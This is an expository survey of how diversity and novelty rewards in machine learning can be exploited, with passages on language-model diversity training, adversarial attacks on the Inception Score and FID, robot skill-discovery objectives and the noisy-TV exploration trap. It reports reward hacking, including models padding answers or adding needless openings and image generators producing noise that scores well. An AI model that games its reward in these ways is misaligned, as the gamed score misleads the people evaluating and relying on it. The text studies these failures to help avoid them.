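| A third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 0.44 |
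| Always A, with new padding each time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Leave out padding for the moment. With the sum, everything depends on the weight. If c is the probability of the wrong answer and A and B share the rest equally, the score is

(1 − c) + α(1 − (1 − c)²/2 − c²)

Its derivative is −1 + α(1 − 3c). For any weight up to 1, the best choice is c = 0, so variety comes with no loss of quality. Above 1, the best choice is c = (1 − 1/α)/3, which is 25% for a weight of 4 and approaches a third as the weight grows. A bonus can therefore look harmless over a wide range of weights and then start to produce wrong answers.

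The product needs no weight, and it is highest for the right policy, half A and half B. But it is higher for a model that is wrong half the time than for one that always gives the same right answer. GX-Chen and colleagues object to this ranking because training may pass through such policies on the way to the best one. The problem is worse if A is the only right answer. The product is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A, and it is highest when the model is wrong half the time.

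In practice, training may never get there. The usual update credits each answer only for its own reward, which is always 0 for a wrong answer, so nothing pushes the model toward wrong answers. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this update as biased because it ignores how each answer changes the rewards of the others, but in this case the bias protects accuracy. DARLING has this protection because it multiplies quality and diversity for each answer separately. A method that multiplies a group's average quality by its variety and gives every answer the result lacks this protection, because a wrong answer earns credit for making the right ones look more varied.

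Neither rule does anything about padding. Under both of them, the last row of the table has the highest score.

### A gate that moves with the prompt

Another repair is a quality gate, a rule that gives the diversity bonus only to outputs that pass a quality test. DIVER does this for mathematics by restricting the bonus to correct answers. Open-ended requests have no correct answer, so their gate needs a threshold on a quality score, and a fixed threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

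*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five answers and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

τ = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 · 3 = 3.5. So an answer can pass the gate and still be worse than most of what the original model wrote.

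The method, called MoDA, then trains the model to play six numbered roles. The instruction is only "You are role 1", and so on, with no description of the roles. Each role answers the prompt, and an answer that passes the gate earns 100 times its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. Every answer also earns a capped quality reward, and loses points if it is too long, switches to another language or mentions its role. Without a role number, the model is meant to answer as usual.

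The paper compares the gate with plain sums in shorter training runs on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of general ability, and distance is the average distance between embeddings of answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward during training | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with a role | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9% | – | 0.13 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.13 |
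| Variety only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.99 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.97 |
| MoDA, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.26 |

With a weight of 10, the model trained on the summed reward gave answers about as different as unrelated texts, and its accuracy in the numbered roles fell almost to zero. Without a role number, the same model was slightly more accurate than the original, so testing only ordinary use would have missed the drop.

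The gate made a weight of 100 usable, a large improvement. We can't tell from the table whether a gate beats a well-chosen sum. It has no results for weights between 1 and 10, and the gated model's answers were only a little more varied than those from the sum with a weight of 1. Longer training raised MoDA's distance to 0.48.

Some of the added variety is plainly useful. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", MoDA named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original model. Other samples seem to vary more superficially. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA gave six different titles, but four of them contain the word "Night" or "Midnight", and *The Night Fire* isn't an obvious choice for such lists. When asked for a rum cocktail, MoDA suggested a mojito and five drinks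 with names like "The Midnight Mallard" that appear to be invented. All six recipes contain rum and lime. However, three of the original model's six suggestions were margaritas, which normally contain tequila.

The gate is also subject to the errors of the reward model behind it. That reward model gives higher scores to long answers, and when the method was used to train another model, GLM-4-9B, the outputs began to include needless openings such as "As a model". GLM-4-9B's score on NoveltyBench, a test that rewards several distinct good answers, fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the openings raised the score to 3.30, recovering only about 40% of the loss, so something else had also lowered it.

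Results on the same test with Qwen3-8B depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, MoDA raised distance from 0.22 to 0.47 and the test score from 4.58 to 5.47. With reasoning, distance rose more, from 0.26 to 0.80, but the score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Passing the gate in training evidently did not guarantee good scores from a different scorer.

### Comparing several judges of an image

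The same problem is harder in image generation, because there is rarely a correct answer to check. Models that draw pictures containing writing are often rewarded for whether software can read the text. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked a model trained on that reward alone for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it. The model drew legible letters in noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds.

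The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty applies to every picture, good or bad, so it also slows down improvements. GARDO applies it only to the pictures whose reward looks least trustworthy, which are about 10% of each batch. To find them, it compares the reward being optimized with two other reward models that play no part in the training target:

uncertainty = win rate under the main reward − average win rate under the other two

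A picture's win rate is the share of the batch it outscores. If a picture beats 90% of the batch on legibility but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores, which average 25%, its uncertainty is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and it will probably receive the penalty.

GARDO rewards variety by amplifying the advantage of high-quality pictures that differ from the rest. It limits the amplification so that a negative advantage can never become positive. This is also a gate, because a bad picture gets no benefit from being unusual.

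He and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model that must find several separate regions of high reward. With a strong penalty on everything, the reward hardly rose. With a weak penalty, the model collapsed onto only a few of the regions. With the diversity term alone, it reached a region that the original model almost never visited, and with the full method it found all the regions.

GARDO's weakness is that the penalty doesn't apply when all three reward models overrate the same kind of picture, because their scores then agree and the uncertainty is low. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. This lets improvements continue, but any flaw the penalty has missed by then becomes part of the reference for later pictures.

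### Variety without a bonus

GX-Chen and colleagues propose dropping the diversity bonus. They argue that varied answers make sense when it is unclear exactly what the user wants. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward function with several possible ones, each with a probability. The model writes n answers, and only the highest score under each reward function counts. The objective is the average of these highest scores.

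Suppose half of the users want answer A, the other half want B, and the model gives each user two answers. Always answering A satisfies half of the users. If the model picks A or B at random each time, each user has a 75% chance of seeing the preferred answer at least once. Replacing B with a wrong answer C lowers the average to 37.5%, so this less accurate policy no longer outranks always answering A. Padding A differently each time leaves the average at 50%, because padding doesn't increase the reward under any of the reward functions.

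In general, if reward function i has probability wᵢ and only one answer satisfies it, which the model gives with probability pᵢ, the objective is

Σ wᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

When all the wᵢ are equal, the best policy gives each of the preferred answers equally often, for any n of at least 2. When they differ, the best policy depends on the number of answers, and it can leave out rare tastes when there are few. For three tastes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best policy with two answers serves the first taste two thirds of the time, the second one third of the time, and the third never. With eight answers, the shares are 41%, 35% and 24%.

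In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics with eight judges for each problem, of which only six, three or one had the right answer. The model had no information about which judges were reliable. ROSA performed better with the bad judges than ordinary training did, and better than cautious methods that used the lowest score or subtracted a margin for disagreement.

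With ROSA, the difficulty lies in choosing the reward functions rather than the variety measure, because someone still has to say which differences users might want. An answer also earns full credit if one flawed function overrates it and no other answer scores as high on that function. In another experiment, four reward functions each required a correct answer in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, and 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges and was just as accurate. GX-Chen and colleagues wanted the long answers to be more detailed and instructive, but the fourth function checks only the final answer and the length. A short solution with an unrelated problem appended, like the one about Bobby's dog, would satisfy it if the text were long enough.

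## Images and behaviours that only a classifier can tell apart

Padding raises a variety score when the measure counts unwanted text. One possible remedy is to have a trained classifier label each item and count items as different only if their labels differ. Extra grain in the background of a picture then doesn't raise the score unless it changes the label. But an optimizer can change the label without changing anything a person would notice.

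### The Inception Score

In 2016 Tim Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score for image generators, and for some years it was the most widely used measure of its kind. It relies on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, such as airliner and fox squirrel. For each image x, the network outputs a probability p(y|x) for every label y. The average of these outputs over all the images is p(y), the overall mix of labels. The score is

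IS = exp( E KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where E is the average over images and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the labels for one image are from the overall mix.

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score is the mutual information between image and label. Writing out the divergence and splitting the logarithm gives

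ln IS = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) ln( p(y|x) / p(y) ) = H(y) − H(y|x)

H(y) is the entropy of the overall mix, which is high when the images cover many classes. H(y|x) is the average entropy of the output for a single image, which is low when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one label. With 1,000 classes, H(y) is at most ln 1000 and H(y|x) is at least 0, so the score can't exceed 1,000. It reaches 1,000 only if every image gets a single label with certainty and all labels occur equally often.

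Variety within a class does not raise the score, just as differences between dogs did not affect the entropy over species. A generator that had memorized one clear photograph per class could score close to the maximum.

Exaggerated samples also raise the score. Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example in which the real data come equally from two bell curves with variance 2, centred on −1 and 1. Because the curves overlap, even the best possible classifier often can't tell which curve a point came from, and the real data score only about 1.2 out of a possible 2. A generator that outputs only extremely large positive and negative numbers scores 2, although such numbers almost never occur in the data.

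### Noise that scores as varied

Plain static does badly on this measure. For images with uniformly random pixels, Barratt and Sharma found that the network's output had an average entropy of 6.5 bits. Since H(y) is at most 9.97 bits, a set of such images can't score above about 11. To score higher, an optimizer has to find particular patterns of noise, which it can do by using the network to calculate how each pixel affects the probability of any label.

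Barratt and Sharma assigned each image one of 1,000 labels in turn, then moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised that label's probability, repeating this 100 times. They started with images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The altered images scored 900.15, when the highest scores in the literature were around 10, but looked no more natural than the originals. Starting from random pixels instead gave 986.10.

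In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues ran attacks in both directions. They turned random pixels into noise images with high scores, and they altered real photographs imperceptibly to make the network's output as uncertain as possible.

| Images | Source | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Alfarra and colleagues | 250.74 |
| The same, each pixel value changed by at most 0.01 | Alfarra and colleagues | 2.88 |
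| Optimized noise, size of ImageNet images | Alfarra and colleagues | 136.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Alfarra and colleagues | 11.54 |
| Optimized noise, size of CIFAR-10 images | Alfarra and colleagues | 94.87 |
| Altered output of an image generator | Barratt and Sharma | 900.15 |
| Altered random pixels | Barratt and Sharma | 986.10 |

The noise images at 136.82 score below real ImageNet photographs but far above CIFAR-10 photographs. Both of Barratt and Sharma's sets score much higher than the ImageNet photographs. Real photographs can't get near 1,000 because many of them are ambiguous to the network. Its average uncertainty about them is 1.97 bits, which limits the score to about 255.

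In related work from 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images by random mutation, keeping the image that a classifier scored highest for each ImageNet class. Many of the results were abstract patterns that people couldn't recognize, yet the classifier's median confidence in the final images, one per class, was about 88%. It labelled one pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus. The collection was extremely varied when judged by the classifier's labels.

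Barratt and Sharma warn that researchers who use the score to choose between models, or to decide when to stop training, also select for images that exploit the network, though more slowly than a deliberate attack would. Small gains in the score may also mean little, because the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs scored between 9.7 and 11.2 on three versions of the network that were about equally accurate.

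### Why a classifier responds to changes nobody sees

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained much of this with simple addition. Suppose a classifier computes its score for a label as a weighted sum of the pixel values, Σ wᵢxᵢ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size m and we change each value by 0.01 in whichever direction helps, the score rises by

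0.01 · 150,528 · m ≈ 1,505m

If the directions are chosen at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.01 · √150,528 · m, or about 3.9m. The chosen pattern shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as random noise of the same strength and is just as hard to see. Adding 10 to a label's score multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Over small changes, real networks often behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

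A classifier may have such weights because the faint patterns carry real information about the label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence for this in 2019. They altered photographs slightly so that a classifier gave them wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. The new classifier did much better than chance on correctly labelled ordinary photographs. So a pattern that means nothing to people can help to classify photographs, and an optimizer can add the pattern to an image without adding the object.

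An ImageNet classifier also has to divide its probability among 1,000 labels, with no label for "none of these", even when an image is far from any photograph. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their classifier with an extra class for the evolved images, its median confidence in newly evolved images was only about 12%. But such a class covers only the kinds of nonsense images that someone has already collected.

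### Can embeddings be fooled in the same way?

Later measures compare embeddings instead of labels. The best known is the Vendi Score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) gives a clear definition. For n items, one fills an n-by-n table with their pairwise similarities, where each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, and divides the table by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities:

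Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

The score is 1 if all n items are identical and n if they have no similarity to each other. For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 1.75 for s = 0.5 and 1.22 for s = 0.9.

Like the determinant, the Vendi Score measures the set as a whole, but it is calculated from whatever similarities it is given. In *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (2025), 300 images for the prompt "A creative architecture" scored 1.53 before further training and 1.7 after one round of it. These scores don't count the kinds of building in the set, because they depend on how similarity was defined, here as exp(−50 · distance). Replacing 50 with a larger number would push the score for the same images toward 300.

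Alfarra and colleagues showed that embeddings can be attacked too. They tested the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of Inception embeddings for two sets of images and is 0 when these match. For each of many real photographs, they adjusted an image of random noise until its embedding was close to the photograph's. The FID between the resulting noise images and ImageNet was only 1.05. They also made invisible changes to ImageNet photographs, and the FID between the altered photographs and the originals was 7,929.

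They didn't compute Vendi Scores, but a Vendi Score based on these embeddings should be about as high for the noise as for the photographs, because it depends only on the embeddings and those match. The second attack suggests that someone could get a high score even more easily by copying one photograph many times and making invisible changes that push the copies' embeddings apart.

The most direct evidence about optimizing the Vendi Score comes from music. *DRAGON* (2025) trained a generator of 32-second instrumental pieces to raise its output's Vendi Score, using embeddings from CLAP, a network for sound and text. The method sorts generated pieces into a more varied set and a less varied set, then trains the generator to imitate the first and avoid the second. This raised the score by 40.84% across 2,185 test pieces, but it distorted the music and made it less pleasant. This failure is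 milder than invisible noise because anyone who listened would notice it.

Training that alternated at random between the Vendi Score and a predictor of how much people would like each piece improved both scores. But the predictor is also based on CLAP embeddings, so a sound that exploits a flaw in CLAP could raise both. The predictor overestimated how much people would like another version of the generator, which was trained only to raise the predictor's score. It rated that version's music above the original generator's 85.2% of the time, while 21 listeners preferred it 60.2% of the time. The listening test didn't include either version trained for variety.

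Recent work on learned quality scores for images has found similar problems. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that when one method follows a score's gradient to improve an image, more steps add unnatural fine-grained noise while the score rises, in one example from 21.81 to 25.07. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic pictures full of visual flaws under a wide range of rewards. Neither paper tested a variety score, but the rewards they studied also rely on trained networks.

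An embedding can be reliable for comparing systems that weren't optimized for it. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used five embedding models to compute Vendi Scores for ideas written by a language model, and its main conclusions held for all five. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if one of the five became the training target.

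There are several partial defences. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* uses image features designed to ignore changes in light and colour, which removes one easy way to raise measured variety. The method of He and colleagues measures variety with features from a network called DINOv3 and relies on the quality gate described earlier. Alfarra and colleagues recomputed the FID with a version of Inception trained on attacked images and found the resulting score harder to manipulate, though it still depends on which features the network has learned.

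### Skills that a classifier can name

The same mutual information appears in robotics, where engineers want a robot to learn many behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, propose a method known as DIAYN. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a skill number z at random, and the robot acts on that number throughout. A classifier then tries to work out z from the states the robot visits, where a state is a description of its position, joint angles and speeds. The reward at each step is

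log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information I(S; Z) between states and skills. With 16 equally likely skills it can't exceed 4 bits, just as the Inception Score can't exceed 1,000.

Inception is fixed, so an optimizer has to search for its weaknesses, whereas DIAYN's classifier trains alongside the robot and learns to recognize whatever differences the robot produces. Its training includes no human judgments about which differences matter.

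Rescaling the robot's movements doesn't change the mutual information. For continuous states, I(S; Z) = h(S) − h(S|Z), the entropy of all the states minus the average entropy within one skill. If f is any smooth, invertible transformation, both entropies change by the same amount, c = E[log |det f′(S)|], which extends the earlier formula for a change of variable to several dimensions. Therefore

I(f(S); Z) = (h(S) + c) − (h(S|Z) + c) = I(S; Z)

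Suppose 16 skills take a robot to 16 places, each 10 metres from the next, and the robot always stops within a metre of the right one. Dividing every distance by 1,000 puts the places a centimetre apart and keeps the errors within a millimetre. In both cases, the robot's stopping point identifies the skill it used, which gives the full 4 bits of information.

Sixteen slightly different poses can therefore score as high as 16 different gaits, and in practice they may well score higher. A classifier that looks at one state at a time will sometimes confuse the gaits, because they all start from the same position and the swinging legs pass through many of the same angles. A robot that holds still in a distinctive pose is easy to identify at almost every step.

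Eysenbach and colleagues noted this problem, writing that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable" without making them meaningfully diverse. To address this, they also rewarded random actions, so that skills had to stay far enough apart for the classifier to recognize them despite the randomness. They report that simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk along curved paths, but never in a straight line.

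*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) later reported worse results for DIAYN. It taught Ant only to strike poses unless the classifier was restricted to the robot's position on the floor. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the average change in state between start and finish was even smaller than when the robots acted at random. More training made DIAYN worse at a hurdle-jumping test. The two groups used different settings, including different kinds of skill codes and different rules for how random the actions should be, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, the extra randomness doesn't reliably produce large movements.

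### LSD: distance in the robot's coordinates

Seohong Park then led three attempts to make the size of a difference count. The first, LSD, gives each skill a direction z and learns a map φ that assigns coordinates to every state. The robot earns a reward for moving across the map in its assigned direction:

E[ (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z ], with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Here s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The condition on the right prevents two states from being farther apart on the map than they are in Euclidean distance, so a large reward requires a large change in the robot's state. Without this condition, the map could exaggerate tiny movements.

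LSD trained Ant to run in almost every direction. In Park and colleagues' tests on Ant and a simulated humanoid, it covered more floor than every other method, including versions of DIAYN restricted to position. The clearest results are from a toy task where a point must reach random goals in a square that extends 80 units each way from the start. Without further training, LSD reached 92% of the goals, compared with 15% for the restricted DIAYN and 5% for ordinary DIAYN. Most of these goals lay far outside the area explored in training, so the test measures how well the skills extend to new places more than how varied they are.

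The new objective also had a degenerate maximum. If the skills have codes such as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), they can all run to the same distant spot, and the map can give that spot equal coordinates in all four directions. Every skill then receives a reward of half the distance travelled. When all skills end in the same place, their average reward is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z̄, where z̄ is the average code. Park and colleagues therefore shifted the codes so that z̄ is zero, which removes any reward for this shortcut. With 16 such codes, Ant learned five ways of walking, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

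When its skills were directions instead of separate codes, LSD learned mainly to travel as far as possible. Giving Ant more than two skill dimensions made some skills move in the same direction, because the floor has only two.

Another weakness is that Euclidean distance depends on scale. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes the same movement count about 57 times as much. Park and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each measurement by its typical variation under random actions, but a robot arm can still produce large distances by waving. When LSD received the full state of an arm and an object on a table, it varied the arm's position but not the object's. The original LSD paper reported success at moving objects, but only after restricting the method to the object's position.

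### CSD: distance as difficulty

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replaced Euclidean distance with a measure of how rarely the robot's current skills produce a given change. Their method, CSD, trains a model to predict the next state s′ from the current state s, with an expected value μ(s) and a table of typical variation Σ(s). The distance is

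d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

If the gripper typically varies by 1 centimetre per step and an object by 0.1 centimetres, an unexpected 1-centimetre movement counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. Changing a quantity's units doesn't change the distance, because its typical variation scales with them. Unlike mutual information, CSD still rewards a larger movement more than a smaller one.

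The distance also changes as the robot learns. In a simulated kitchen, sliding a cabinet door open brought a large reward at first. Once the robot could do it reliably, that movement became ordinary and brought less reward, and the robot went on to lift a kettle and open a microwave.

With 16 skills, CSD completed an average of 10 of the kitchen's 13 tasks, compared with 4 for DIAYN and 2 for LSD. The test was lenient, because a task counted if the robot completed it in any one of 50 attempts. Park and colleagues also tried rescaling each quantity for LSD, using data from random behaviour in one version and from the robot's recent movements in another. Neither version learned to move objects, which suggests that CSD's learned distance did more than correct for differences in scale.

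CSD still favors large changes, so it may never find skills that require slow movement, such as pouring a drink carefully. Park and colleagues also hadn't tested it on camera images, where the model would have to predict the pixels of the next image.

### METRA: distance as travel time

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the robot needs to get from one to the other. This distance doesn't depend on how the states are represented, so it works the same for joint angles and images. The method keeps LSD's reward for moving across a learned map, but it requires the map to place two states at most 1 unit apart if the robot can move between them in a single step.

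This limits how much training can gain from varied poses. If a robot can get from any pose to any other in 10 steps, two poses can be at most 10 units apart on the map, while a place 200 steps away can be 200 units away. Since the map has only a few dimensions, training uses them for the kinds of change that take longest, which on an open floor means travelling.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. Only METRA learned to move both a four-legged robot and a humanoid in different directions from camera images alone. Methods designed to reach every possible state mostly produced chaotic movements, because the joints allow an almost unlimited number of new positions. But METRA's results relied on a coloured floor that let the robot see where it was.

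The original comparison shows coverage only in graphs, but Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Divide, Discover, Deploy* on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They scored how much the skills differed in where the robot went and how it turned. METRA scored 9.83 for position and 0.21 for turning, while DIAYN scored 0.39 and 1.07. METRA's skills were about 25 times as varied as DIAYN's in position but only a fifth as varied in turning.

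The reason is probably the same one that rules out poses. A robot can keep walking away from where it started, but when it turns in place it is never more than half a circle from any other heading, so turning can't produce long distances. METRA's score would therefore reflect little of the variety in a robot's headings, even if that were the variety someone wanted.

The map also understates travel time when a trip is easy in only one direction. Its distances are the same both ways, so they can't exceed the shorter of the two travel times. If a robot can drop off a ledge in 5 steps but needs 500 to climb back, the top and bottom can be at most 5 units apart. Because METRA rewards straight-line movement on the map, it may also miss skills that double back.

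### What engineers still had to add

Cathomen and colleagues wanted skills that a real robot could perform safely, and they made several choices by hand:

- They divided the robot's state into parts, such as position, turning, height and tilt, and gave each part its own skill code.
- For each part, they chose an algorithm. METRA suited position, which has no limit, and DIAYN suited bounded quantities such as tilt.
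- They added mirrored copies of each movement to the training data, so that the robot would learn left and right turns alike.
- A "style" reward encouraged a stable posture, and the robot received a weight that told it how much this mattered at any moment.
- Penalties discouraged fast joint movements, high forces and positions beyond the joints' limits.

The style reward made the robot much safer, cutting unwanted thigh contact from 4.04% of steps to 0.03%. It also made the skills easier to tell apart, perhaps because a robot that doesn't stumble behaves more consistently.

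To test the choice of algorithms, the researchers trained another program to reach random places on rough ground by combining the skills. Every set of skills in the table was trained with the style reward and the penalties.

| Algorithm | Variety of positions | Variety of turning | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN for both parts together | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA for both parts together | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
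| DIAYN for each part separately | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for each part separately | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |
| Walking controller designed by hand | – | – | 87% |

The mixed version was the only one that did reasonably well in both kinds of variety, though it led in neither, and it came close to the hand-designed controller. Its results had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so the exact gap is uncertain. The skills also worked on the real robot without further training, and an operator could combine them, for example by making the robot walk while tilting.

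Adding mirroring made the skills easier to understand but didn't raise the variety scores. It also stopped the robot from learning to lift just one of its four feet, a skill it learned without mirroring.

The researchers then put a 10-kilogram box in the simulation and added its position to the things the skills should vary. The robot rarely learned to walk up to the box before interacting with it. When it did learn to push the box, it often rammed it, since a violent collision changes the box's position just as effectively as a careful push.

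## Rewards for novelty and sources of pure randomness

The measures so far score a finished set or a distribution. Engineers also reward variety over time, mostly in reinforcement learning. A program exploring a maze, called an agent, may get no reward until it reaches a distant exit, so engineers add an intrinsic reward, which the agent earns from its own experience whenever it encounters something new. A random source, such as a screen of static, can give the agent new observations, and therefore rewards, forever.

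### A lamp and a coin

Three rewards for novelty are common:

- A count bonus rewards rarely seen observations. If an observation has occurred N times before, seeing it again earns 1/√(N + 1).
- A prediction-error reward requires a model that predicts the next observation. The agent earns −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what then happened. Many versions use the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome instead.
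- A state-entropy reward is the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits.

Suppose an agent can press a switch that always turns on a lamp, or a button that flips a fair coin. After n presses of either one, its model assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to an outcome seen k times, and its reward for the next outcome is −log₂ of that outcome's probability. The lamp comes on every time, so the agent earns log₂((n + 2)/(n + 1)) bits for the next press. It earns 1 bit for the first press, 0.58 for the second and 0.0014 for the thousandth, and the total for N presses is log₂(N + 1). For the coin, the model's probabilities settle near 1/2, so the agent keeps earning about 1 bit per flip.

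| Reward over 1,000 presses | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, total | 10 bits | 1,004 bits |
| Count bonus, total | 62 | 87 |
| Entropy of the outcomes | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The count bonus for the coin fades because a coin has only two faces. Static is worse because almost no frame repeats, so an exact count gives nearly every frame the full bonus of 1. State entropy has the same weakness if the state includes what is on a screen. An agent that sits in front of a television with 1,000 equally likely pictures gets about 10 bits, while one that divides its time evenly among 100 rooms gets 6.6.

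### The television in the maze

Researchers know this as the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the thought experiment in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal, and the environment gave it a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. The agent never got there without an intrinsic reward, but with a prediction-error reward it typically learned to get there every time.

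They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They tested two ways of describing each image before predicting the next one. The first passes the image through a network with fixed random weights. The second trains a network to work out which action the agent took from two successive images, so its features should keep whatever the agent can affect and drop the rest. The television drastically slowed learning with both methods, though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

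The second method offers little protection here because the agent's own action changes the channel. *CIG* (2026) notes more generally that such features can filter out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but the reward is still a raw prediction error, which random transitions keep high.

Burda and colleagues had to build this test because they hadn't seen the problem in ordinary games. Across 48 Atari games, agents trained on prediction error alone outscored random play in 70% of the games with the first method and 75% with the second. The researchers suggest that designers lay out games so that looking for new things earns points. In such games, prediction error is a good proxy for progress.

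*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) later reported a trap in one of those Atari games, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept entering and leaving mazes and dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' locations or the explosions. It covered less and less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

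### Uncertainty that learning can and can't remove

More data would remove reducible (epistemic) uncertainty but not irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent doesn't know this. The first flip earns 1 bit of surprise. After many flips, the average falls to 0.47 bits. Learning has removed 0.53 bits and can't remove the rest. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model earns the entropy of each transition, so it will look for the most random ones.

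Mavor-Parker and colleagues split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. Bias is how far the model's average prediction would be from the true average, and variance is how much the prediction depends on which data the model was trained on. An exploring agent should go where the variance is high, because more data will lower it. But the agent observes only the total error, which can be large because of noise alone.

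The boundary also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model, or hidden information can make a perfectly regular process unpredictable to the agent, which leads to the same trap.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. Their network predicts the next observation, along with a variance σ² for each part of it, and the reward is

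squared error − η · σ²

where η is a weight, usually 1. To learn σ², training minimizes (squared error)/σ² + λ log σ². Predicting a high variance shrinks the first term but raises the second. With λ = 1, the best σ² is the average squared error that the network should expect. Static with an average squared error of 0.25 then earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

In grid worlds with four and six rooms, a noisy television hardly affected an agent rewarded for prediction error minus the noise, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places. In Bank Heist, subtracting the noise made the car cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

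Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that σ² contains only noise. If the network predicts a large error for something it could still learn, subtracting σ² cancels the reward for learning it. They add that the noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs them most.

A different approach trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. According to *CIG*, the predictions are similar for noise but differ where the models haven't yet learned enough to generalize. This requires training and running several models instead of one.

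An agent can avoid being trapped by a random source without these repairs. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered an entire 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. The agent's reward comes from a model of how states relate in time.

### Rewarding learning progress

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in a model's predictions. The simplest version trains the model on one observation and rewards the drop in error on that same observation. This can still reward noise. Suppose the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is randomly 0 or 1. If each training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward the outcome, the error falls by a tenth, so the step is rewarded even though the outcome is random.

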